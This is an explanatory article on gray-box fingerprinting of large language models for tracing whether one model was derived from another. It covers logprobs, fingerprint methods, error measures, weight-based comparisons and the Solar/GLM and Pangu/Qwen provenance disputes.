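# Gray-box fingerprinting of large language models for tracing their origin and enforcing licences

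## What is gray-box fingerprinting of a language model?

Gray-box fingerprinting is a family of tests for whether one language model descends from another. The tester sends queries to the model in question and uses the probabilities returned with the text, without access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). In a typical case, a developer publishes a model, weights included, under a licence that requires credit or forbids commercial use. Months later, a company starts selling access to a model it describes as its own, but the answers resemble those of the published model and contain the same odd mistakes. The developer suspects that the company took the published model, trained it a little further and renamed it. Because the model runs on the company's servers, the developer can only open an account and send queries.

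Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that the team behind Llama3-V, a 2024 model, built it on someone else's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper attribution. After public scrutiny, the team admitted this and withdrew Llama3-V. Fingerprinting helped to expose the copying, according to *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). A paid service gives an outsider less information than a published model does, and gray-box methods try to use as much of that information as possible.

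A match in such a test is evidence that one model descends from another. It does not establish that anyone broke a licence or stole anything, since many licences permit this kind of reuse.

The base model is the model whose descendants the auditor is looking for, and the suspect model is the one under investigation. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms. A derived model is one made by changing another model's weights through further training, merging with a third model, or quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. For Shao and colleagues, a derived model is one that keeps a substantial part of the parameters its parent learned. Distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, copies no weights, so a distilled model is not a derived model in this sense unless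 it also started from the old model's weights.

A company can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, by adding hidden instructions to every query or giving the model retrieved documents. So a suspect model that answers quite differently from the base model could still be an exact copy of it.

### From logits to logprobs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them, and its last layer turns that list into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the model applies a function called softmax, which makes every score positive and makes them all add up to 1:

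pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability and n is the vocabulary size. The example below uses the prompt "The capital of Australia is", invented logits and a vocabulary of only three tokens to keep the arithmetic small.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
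| Sydney | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| Melbourne | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The third column adds up to 11.11, and dividing each entry by that total gives the probabilities. A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a token certain to come next and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that the sum of the logprobs of all the tokens in a passage is the logarithm of the probability of the whole passage.

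Logprobs also keep most of the information in the logits. Neighbouring logprobs in the table differ by 1, as the logits do. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same probabilities. A complete set of logprobs therefore fixes the logits up to one unknown constant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) relies on this to identify which model produced a given output, because most model services return probabilities or logprobs but not logits.

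Most services do not return the complete set, either. Real vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, and customers usually get only a top-k list, which gives the k most probable next tokens with their logprobs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a small model, gpt-4o-mini, is asked to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV show is", with k set to 3. The list contains "My" at −0.479 (a probability of 62%), "one" at −1.729 (18%) and "the" at −2.979 (5%). "My" is presumably first because the model tends to begin by repeating the sentence. The other 15% belongs to tokens not on the list.

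OpenAI's current API reference, *Create chat completion*, caps k at 20. Short lists of top tokens can be a handicap. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model before and after further training to work out what the training taught it. The method has difficulty when a service returns only the top five tokens and the two models' lists hardly overlap.

Still, even a short list carries information that the text lacks. A second model might give Canberra the same 0.665 but swap the probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne. If both services always return the most probable token, both answer "Canberra" every time, so their text can't distinguish them on this prompt. The top-3 lists distinguish them with one query to each. If the services instead pick tokens at random according to the probabilities, a customer who gets only text can ask each one 100 times and count the answers. The first model should answer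 "Sydney" about 24 times and the second about 9 times, each give or take three or four. This also distinguishes the models, but it takes a hundred times as many queries and is hopeless for a token with a probability of one in a million.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model that its derived models tend to keep and unrelated models lack. For example, *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares 32 models by giving them the same 250 prompts on geography, history, code and other subjects and recording the tokens each model ranks as most likely to come next. The similarity of two models on a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and the pair's score is the average over all prompts. This is a passive fingerprint, meaning that the auditor can find it without anyone having prepared the model beforehand. Wu,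 Zhao and Chen also read the same kind of list from inside the network, which requires white-box access.

A developer plants a proactive fingerprint in a model before releasing it. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) trains the base model on 100 ordinary news texts until it has memorised them. To check a suspect, it obtains the probability the suspect assigns to each of those texts and to versions with some of the words replaced. If the suspect has inherited the memorisation, it will tend to assign a higher probability to the original than to its variants. Some texts are more probable than their variants in any model, so *EverTracer* subtracts the same measurement taken on a reference model trained on other texts from the same source. Many older proactive methods instead train the model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger phrase, so checking a suspect requires only the text of its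 reply.

Planting a fingerprint doesn't help trace copies of a model that are already in circulation, and changing the weights can slightly reduce the model's quality. A passive fingerprint works on models released years ago, but nobody designed the trait to be unique, so the auditor has to show that unrelated models lack it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes conclusions from passive traits as generally probabilistic, without cryptographic guarantees.

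Researchers use the word "watermark" in two ways. Most often it means a signal in generated text, such as a slight bias in word choice that a detector can pick up later. This kind of watermark traces the text, but the auditor is asking about the model. Many researchers also speak of watermarking a model, meaning planting a trait in it. Shao and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for passive traits and call anything planted a watermark, as do Liu and colleagues. The copyright survey by Xu and colleagues counts both kinds as fingerprints, calling passive ones "intrinsic" and planted ones "invasive". Different papers have called the trigger-and-reply technique "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". From here on, "proactive fingerprint" means a planted trait, and "watermark" means a signal in generated text.

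### Three levels of access

What an auditor can measure depends on what the suspect's operator lets outsiders see.

| Access to the suspect | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can compute | Who can normally get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and all outputs | Direct comparison of weights or internal activity, plus everything in the rows below | Whoever holds the model; anyone at all if the weights are public |
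| Gray-box | Generated text and token probabilities, in full or for the top k | Which of two tokens is more probable and by how much; the overlap of top-k lists; the probability of a passage, if the service scores it | Customers of a service that returns logprobs |
| Black-box | Generated text only | Exact replies, style, and rough token frequencies from many repeated queries | Any customer |

The table covers access to the suspect model only. The auditor usually has more access to the base model, because they either work for the developer who trained it or have downloaded its public weights. Hu and colleagues assume full access to the base model and query access to the suspect, and Shao and colleagues give the auditor full control over the original model.

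That asymmetry shapes much of the design of these methods, which do their computationally heavy work on the base model. LLMPrint, by Hu and colleagues, uses the base model's weights to build prompts on which that model slightly favours one token over another, then checks whether the suspect has the same preferences. In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) keep the base model's last layer and test whether the suspect's outputs could have come from it. In EverTracer, the owner trains a reference model. An auditor can also quantize or retrain copies of the base model and measure how much a fingerprint changes before querying the suspect.

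Some of these methods therefore need more access than "gray-box" suggests. A journalist or regulator checking whether a service descends from someone's unpublished model would have at best gray-box access to both models, and so could not run LLMPrint, for example, without the owner's help.

### The disputed meaning of "gray-box"

Researchers disagree about what "gray-box" covers, which affects who gets credit for which methods. Hu and colleagues define gray-box access as access to token probabilities, either all of them or only the top k. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier method for tracing a model's origin had used this access.

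Going by labels, that is nearly right. Going by what earlier methods used, it is wrong. Yang and Wu had compared a suspect's logits with the base model's last layer in 2024, and had shown how to recover the full probabilities from a service that returns only the top few, or even only the top one. They called the setting black-box, on the grounds that everything goes through the service's query interface. Finlayson and colleagues used probabilities from such interfaces to identify models in the same year. EverTracer, which appeared in early September 2025 and shortly before LLMPrint, even has the label: Xu and colleagues call it a gray-box framework and check suspects through generated text and the accompanying logits or loss values. They also list the method of Yang and Wu among those that typically assume white-box access, since they count full logits as full access. So a single method has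 been black-box to its own authors, white-box to a competitor and gray-box by the definition in LLMPrint. (In their introduction, Hu and colleagues describe the gray-box setting more cautiously as "largely unexplored", which is easier to defend.)

Other authors define gray-box access more broadly. Liu and colleagues, who spell it "grey-box", apply the term to any access that exposes limited internal information, and they include methods that read a model's internal representations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts internal activations and the right to fine-tune a model in the same category as logprobs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the position of a company that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs, prompts and configuration, a meaning that has little to do with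 probabilities.

At least one paper, *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), on adjusting models at the time of use, defines gray-box access more narrowly, counting softmax probabilities as black-box and only raw logits as gray-box. This distinction matters little for fingerprinting, because a full set of probabilities gives the logits up to one constant. Shao and colleagues use no middle category and treat all access through queries as black-box. The terms are also used inconsistently outside fingerprinting. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data, notes that some research presented as black-box is really gray-box.

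From here on, gray-box access means being able to query a model and see its token probabilities, for the whole vocabulary or only the top few tokens, but not its weights or internal activity. Access to raw logits also counts. *Diff Mining* uses the term in much the same way, as does *AttnDiff* (2026), a fingerprinting method that mainly uses a model's internal attention patterns but has a gray-box variant. For any other paper, it is safer to check which outputs the test used than to rely on the label.

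### Measuring errors

A similarity score means little until the auditor knows what unrelated models score. The gray-box pilot in *AttnDiff* compared two suspect models with Google's Gemma-2-2b, using the logprobs each model gave on 60 pairs of prompts. A model built on Gemma scored 0.96, but an unrelated model from the Qwen family scored 0.86, which would look like a strong match on its own. Subtracting each model's logprobs on the original prompt from those on an altered version lowered the scores to 0.82 and 0.58, which widened the gap. The pilot tested one related and one unrelated model, so these results are only an illustration.

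The auditor therefore picks a threshold and flags every suspect that scores above it. Two rates describe how well that works:

- The true positive rate is the number of derived models flagged, divided by the number of derived models tested.
- The false positive rate is the number of unrelated models flagged, divided by the number of unrelated models tested.

Suppose three derived models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unrelated ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.75 catches two of the three derived models and flags no unrelated one. Lowering it to 0.5 catches all three but also wrongly flags one unrelated model. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because the unrelated model at 0.7 scores higher than the derived model at 0.6.

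The AUC (the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate) measures how well a test performs without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores above a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the derived model scores higher in eight of the nine such pairs, for an AUC of 0.89. Wu and colleagues report 0.90 using the models' output distributions and 0.87 using only the top five tokens, a small drop on the models they tested. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants using a single logprob per token and got AUCs between 0.85 and 1.00.

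A test with a high AUC can still be a poor one, because AUC covers every threshold, including lax ones that no responsible auditor would use. Someone about to accuse a company needs a strict threshold, where false positives are very rare, and a test with an AUC of 0.9 may catch few derived models there. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting either the whole ROC curve or the true positive rate at a stated maximum false positive rate.

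Papers also use the same names for measures that count different things. Hu and colleagues count models. TokenPrint counts pairs of models, and its AUC measures how well the method identifies pairs from the same lineage group, which is a looser relation than parent and child. In EverTracer, Xu and colleagues count texts. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of texts outside the planted set are mistaken for memorised ones. This 5% is not the chance of accusing an innocent company.

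The choice of unrelated models matters at least as much. Hu and colleagues use descendants of other base models, while Kim and Lee use models from the same family as the base, which are harder to distinguish from true descendants. A method with a false positive rate near zero on the first kind may still have a higher rate on the second.

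## Why can outside auditors rarely inspect a model's weights?

An auditor who has a suspect model's weights can usually check quickly which model it was derived from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that takes about two minutes on a laptop and reads only 100 to 300 MB of a published model of about 15 GB. They tested it on 120 pairs of a published model and a possible parent. The tool identified the parent in all 13 true pairs and raised no false alarms on the other 107.

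Anyone can download those models, but an auditor would need the operator's cooperation to inspect a suspect available only through an API (an interface for sending queries from a program). Xu and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume white-box access in that setting, and Shao and colleagues consider white-box methods best suited to published models. Such methods still matter here because an auditor may get the weights later, for instance through a court, and public disputes about copied models have depended on these methods.

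### Comparing the weights

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, begin by stringing all of a model's weights into one very long list and treating it as a vector, an arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. They then measure the angle between this vector and the base model's, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

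Zeng and colleagues compared 14 models with LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. The ten derived models all scored above 0.995, including one that its developers had trained extensively on Chinese text and one that they had extended to images. The other four, which were trained from scratch, scored at most 0.015. They included LLaMA-2, Meta's successor to LLaMA.

Someone who copies a model might try to train away its similarity to the original. Zeng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an added penalty on that similarity. As the similarity fell, the model's benchmark scores dropped towards random guessing. This suggests that hiding a copy this way makes it perform worse, though the evidence is one experiment on one model.

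Rearranging the weights takes much less work. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have many interchangeable internal units. Swapping two units along with their connections moves thousands of numbers to new places in the list but leaves the output unchanged. A copier can also rescale the weights in attention, the part of each layer that controls how much each earlier token contributes. Attention multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, and only the product affects the output. A copier could therefore double every query weight and halve every key weight without changing the output, just as 3 × 2 and 6 × 1 both equal 6.

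HuRef therefore compares products in which these disguises cancel. One of them is

M = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and X holds the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) of a chosen set of tokens. Suppose a copier reorders the embedding dimensions with a matrix P and also disguises the attention weights with any invertible matrix C. The new embeddings are XP, the new query matrix is P⁻¹W_Q C, and the new key matrix, once transposed, is C⁻¹W_Kᵀ P. The product becomes

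(XP)(P⁻¹ W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ P)(P⁻¹ Xᵀ) = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

Each disguise is multiplied by its own inverse and cancels out. Two similar products cover the other weight matrices in the layer. Zeng and colleagues use only the last two layers and rare tokens, whose embeddings change least in later training. With these products, the ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored between 0.91 and almost 1, and the four unrelated models scored at most 0.03.

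The guarantee covers only disguises that leave both the architecture and the output unchanged, so it does not apply if a copier adds layers or accepts slightly different output.

### Comparing internal activity

A second approach compares what happens inside two models while they process the same text. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of models the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded the activations, the numbers each layer passes on. Two models may have different numbers of units, and the units have no common order, so REEF uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares activations without matching units one by one.

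For each model, CKA builds a 200-by-200 table of how similar the model's activations are for every pair of texts. If X is the matrix of activations, with one row per text, the simplest version of the table is K = XXᵀ. CKA then subtracts the row and column averages, which gives a centered table K′, and does the same for the other model's table L. The score is

CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σ L′ᵢⱼ²)

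This score is again the cosine similarity of the two centered tables. Reordering a model's units or multiplying all its activations by the same positive number does not change it.

Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.96 on average against their parent, while unrelated models scored 0.24. Layer 18 alone was enough to separate the two groups, with averages of 0.997 for derived models and 0.222 for unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method still worked after further training on up to 700 billion tokens, and after pruning that removed up to 90% of the parameters.

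REEF needs the suspect model's activations, not its weights, but an ordinary customer gets neither. Other methods use gradients, which show how each weight would change in response to a training example. Shao and colleagues knew of only one such method for language models, TensorGuard.

### Comparing statistics of each layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each layer of a model to four numbers, the standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the weights in its query, key, value and output attention matrices. Plotting these numbers from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The researchers rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compute the correlation between matching curves of two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves by interpolation.

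The curves change little even after a good deal of further training. Nvidia built Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two models' curves are virtually identical. The weakness is that unrelated models' curves can also correlate, whereas with HuRef unrelated models score close to zero. Most of the other pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, presumably because the spread of the weights changes with depth in similar ways in many transformers.

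Spectral methods use the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models with two spectral measures. The coarse one takes the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared singular values, then correlates the two models' resulting curves across layers. It distinguished three groups of pairs, namely independently trained models, models of different sizes from one series, and models with a common base. Yoon and colleagues' method recognised common bases just as well, but its scores for the other two groups overlapped.

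The coarse measure is less new than it looks. The square root equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the matrix. When the weights average close to zero, as they usually do, this is the standard deviation times a constant, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. The two methods should therefore agree closely on attention matrices. The improvement presumably comes from the feed-forward matrices (the other large part of each layer), which Chen and colleagues include. Yoon and colleagues leave them out of the main fingerprint because a copier can change them directly when converting a model to another architecture.

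The fine measure takes the 256 directions that each matrix stretches most and checks how far they have rotated. It can compare only models with the same architecture. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a copy fine-tuned on a tenth of Alpaca, a set of example instructions, and 0.889 against a copy fine-tuned on all of it. The older methods gave both copies 0.998 or more. But Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208 against its official Instruct version, so a low score doesn't mean that two models are unrelated. The fine measure is useful for estimating how heavily someone has retrained a known descendant.

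| Method | What it compares | The least an operator would have to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | Three matrices for each of the last two layers |
| REEF | Activations on the same texts | One table of similarities between texts for each layer tested |
| Attention statistics | Spread of the attention weights | Four numbers per layer |
| Spectral, coarse | Overall size of each weight matrix | Seven numbers per layer |
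| Spectral, fine | Most-stretched directions of each matrix | 256 directions for each matrix |

### Why operators keep the weights closed

An outsider can't compute the numbers in the files the table describes without the model, and can't check the ones an operator sends. Size isn't the obstacle, because all the files except those in the last row are small.

Operators also have little reason to help. Sharing the weights could give an accuser proof that a company copied a model, and even a company that did no copying would be taking a risk for its accuser's benefit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) expect developers to limit auditors' access unless the law requires otherwise. As an example, they cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, in which the company argued that there would always be better ways to verify an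 AI system than direct access to source code. They call that claim unsubstantiated.

Developers keep weights secret partly to protect trade secrets and partly because other people could misuse a leaked model. Partial disclosure can be risky too. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Zeng and colleagues decided against publishing HuRef's matrix products because these could reveal the model's size and the distribution of its weights. Instead, they turn the products into a computer-generated picture of a dog, designed so that models with the same base produce similar dogs.

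Even with full disclosure, the weights an auditor sees may not be the ones customers use. An operator could show the auditor a legitimate model and keep serving the copied one, which Zeng and colleagues call a substitution attack. Querying the live service largely avoids this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts it as a main advantage of black-box audits that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because an operator that recognises the auditor's account can send its queries to a different model.

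### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need more than the ability to query a model. They focus mainly on dangerous or discriminatory behaviour, but several of their arguments also apply to tracing a model's origin. No finite set of queries covers everything a model might do. A developer that knows the test can change the model's answers to it and leave the rest of the model alone. An outsider also can't distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effects of the filters around it, so a fingerprint missing from the output may still be present in the weights.

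They also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, code, training data and development records. This could be more useful than the weights for tracing a model's origin. A complete training log shows whether a model started from random numbers or from someone else's model, whereas comparing weights can only indicate which is more likely.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. For a suspected copy, an auditor can sensibly query the model first and ask for the weights if the results justify it.

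An auditor could get that deeper access in several ways:

- **A court or regulator orders disclosure.** Casper and colleagues point to EU product liability rules, under which a defendant may have to disclose evidence to people claiming damages. Those rules concern harm from products, so they are a precedent for compelled disclosure and not a ready-made tool for a dispute over a model licence. A court will also usually want some grounds before it orders anything, and a gray-box match could help to supply them.
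- **A trusted intermediary inspects the model.** Auditors could work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or so inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. For remote work, they suggest an interface through which auditors run white-box tests without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could develop the tests on a mock model first.
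- **Secure hardware runs the comparison.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement of what they loaded. An operator could load the weights there with an agreed fingerprinting program, and only the score would come out.
- **The operator proves the result mathematically.** Zeng and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the weights, and then proves that it computed the fingerprint from those weights. If the base model is public, the operator can prove its similarity score against that model in the same way.

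Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs must also cover the service that customers use. Otherwise, the operator can submit one model for inspection and sell access to another. Zeng and colleagues intend the same commitment to cover the model's answers, but proving every answer would take a lot of computation for a large model. Each of these methods also requires the operator's consent or an authority that can compel it.

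### Solar Open and GLM

An auditor who has a model's weights can still misread them. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, published an analysis of Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage. According to KoreaTechDesk, the analysis suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Both models were public, so anyone could compare them.

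At the time of the social media argument, Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one of them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation cited 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters. Sionic AI's later reanalysis gives the figure as 0.99. The similarity varies from layer to layer, which may explain the difference.

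LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers inside a network at a manageable size. As part of it, the network multiplies each internal dimension by a learned factor. These factors usually start at 1, and in most models they stay largely positive. That is enough to make any two lists of them look alike. Take two invented models with three dimensions each:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Mean |
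| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The factors rise steadily in A but dip in the middle in B. Even so, a · b = 0.8 + 0.7 + 1.2 = 2.7 and the lengths are √3.08 and √2.49, so the cosine similarity is 2.7 / 2.769 = 0.975.

Subtracting each model's mean leaves (−0.2, 0, 0.2) for A and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) for B. The sum of the products is now −0.02 + 0 + 0.02 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. All of the original 2.7 came from the means (3 × 1.0 × 0.9). Cosine similarity after this subtraction is called the Pearson correlation. A slightly retrained copy of A, with factors of 0.81, 1.00 and 1.19, would still have a correlation of 1 with the original.

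HuRef can use plain cosine similarity because it compares all the weights or products of them. Most weights in a language model are spread roughly evenly around zero, so they have hardly any shared mean to inflate the score.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* corrects the company's own accusation that Solar was derived from GLM. In the layer where the two models are most alike, the cosine similarity is 0.99 but the correlation is 0.02. Averaged over matching layers, the figures are 0.95 and 0.01. If Solar were derived from GLM, matching layers should be clearly more similar than mismatched ones, but mismatched layers have almost the same cosine similarity, 0.94.

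The reanalysis also includes comparisons that the accusation lacked. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known connection with either model, had a similarity of about 0.99 with both, but a correlation of only about 0.02 with each. INTELLECT-3, which its developers fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, had a similarity and a correlation of about 1.0 with its parent, even though more than 90% of the LayerNorm factors in the first three layers had changed slightly.

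The original evidence was worthless because unrelated models produce it too. The low correlation supports Upstage because it rules out light fine-tuning of the kind that produced INTELLECT-3. It can't rule out every kind of copying, because the factors make up less than 0.0002% of the parameters and a determined copier could reset them. Sionic AI draws the same conclusion and recommends applying HuRef and REEF.

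Upstage responded by disclosing the model's entire training record at a public session in Seoul on 2 January, which was broadcast live on YouTube, The Asia Business Daily reported. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box", and Upstage gave it voluntarily because its place in a national project was at risk. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, compared the LayerNorm argument to opening two English dictionaries and remarking on how similar they are. The next day, Ko apologised for the alarm the sudden allegation had caused and explained that the matter had seemed important enough to raise before further checks.

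The two models were similar in design. Both are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), dated two days after the apology, says the team kept its expert settings close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also describes differences, such as a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and training on 20 trillion tokens. The models also shared some code. Kim told Digital Today that Upstage had reused parts of an open-source codebase under a licence open to anyone, and had since corrected the wording of its attribution. Solar would have been a derived model only if it had shared weights, and two models can have similar designs and some of the same code without sharing weights.

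### Pangu and Qwen

An earlier dispute had a less clear outcome. In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues, writing as the "Honest AGI Community", used their attention statistics to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continues training it. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, ranging from 0.867 for the query matrices to 0.973 for the output matrices. Huawei's documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, so if the claim is right, the fingerprint survived extensive further training.

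This evidence was better than the first Solar analysis because it used correlation and included other pairs of models for comparison, but it isn't conclusive. A score of 0.927 is far above the usual 0.3 to 0.7, but Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 between different models within the Qwen family. Ordinary fine-tuned descendants score very close to 1. Upcycling and long training could explain why this score is lower, and Yoon and colleagues found strong similarities in a documented case, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. One case is little evidence of how often unrelated models reach 0.927.

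Bin Adil and Aamir report that Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen, that the repository containing the analysis went offline, and that no neutral party could rerun it during the dispute. Shao and colleagues cite a second study that also pointed to Qwen2.5. It used MDIR, which looks for the exact transformation connecting two models' weight matrices and estimates how likely such a match would be by chance.

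## Which probabilities do model services return, and how reliable are they?

An auditor who can't get a model's weights can run a gray-box test only if the suspect's service returns token probabilities, and most services don't. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. They counted each model offered by one provider at one network address as an endpoint. Of the 813 endpoints listed, 710 answered a one-letter test prompt, and 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities on request. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five per token, xAI returned eight, and the others returned 20.

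The 164 models included all of xAI's at the time, several from OpenAI, and models with published weights from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The leading developers have become more restrictive since that 2025 survey.

### What the leading developers return now

Three of the four entries below come from the companies' documentation: OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, xAI's *Chat Completions* and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The entry for Google comes from a thread on its developer forum, J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

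| Developer | Logprobs | As of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | None from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the setting only with reasoning switched off | 25 November 2026 |
| xAI | None from Grok 4.20 or anything newer; up to eight per token from older models | 24 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Ignores the setting in the interface that accepts OpenAI-style requests | 23 October 2026 |
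| Google | None from the Gemini 3 series; Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns them | 26 August 2026 |

The Google entry has the weakest support. The person who answered J_Kvt wrote that the missing logprobs were "WAI" (working as intended), but the thread doesn't show whether that person works for Google. If the answer is right, Google has reversed its position, since its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* teaches developers to read the logprobs of the chosen token and its alternatives. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's newest models return logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules them out for GPT-6 Astra in its entry of 3 September, but the entry of 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention them.

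Much of this restriction applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, usually hidden from the customer, before they answer. Even if such a model returned logprobs for its answer, they would be hard to compare, because each probability depends on all the text before it, including hidden reasoning that can differ between requests.

Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee a full list of logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum apparently from spring 2026, a developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All four returned the logprob of each generated token, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1, which returned up to five. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. An auditor therefore has to test each endpoint and check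 that the response contains logprobs, because xAI and Anthropic ignore an unsupported request without reporting an error.

These interfaces give logprobs only for the tokens the model generates, but some fingerprinting methods need the probability of a passage the auditor has chosen. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of how AI agents use the information in their prompts, reports this problem with commercial models. The researchers instead asked a yes-or-no question and subtracted the logprob of "no" from that of "yes", which they considered a weaker measurement. Of the closed services they tried, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini allowed this. The others either rejected the request or returned no usable logprobs.

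The largest developers' policies may matter less for tracing a copied model than they seem to, because the typical suspect is a company serving a modified version of somebody's published model. Providers that host published models made up much of the 23%. But any operator can switch logprobs off, and one that wants to hide its model's origin has a reason to do so.

### Why identical requests give different logprobs

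When a service returns logprobs, they often vary slightly between requests for the same prompt. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each possible next token fluctuated around an average.

A model's choice of words is a separate, deliberate source of randomness. A service controls it by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs at T = 1, so the temperature affects which token the model picks first but not the logprobs for that position. It does affect the logprobs from the second token on, because a different first token changes the text the model is continuing. This is a good reason to use only the first token.

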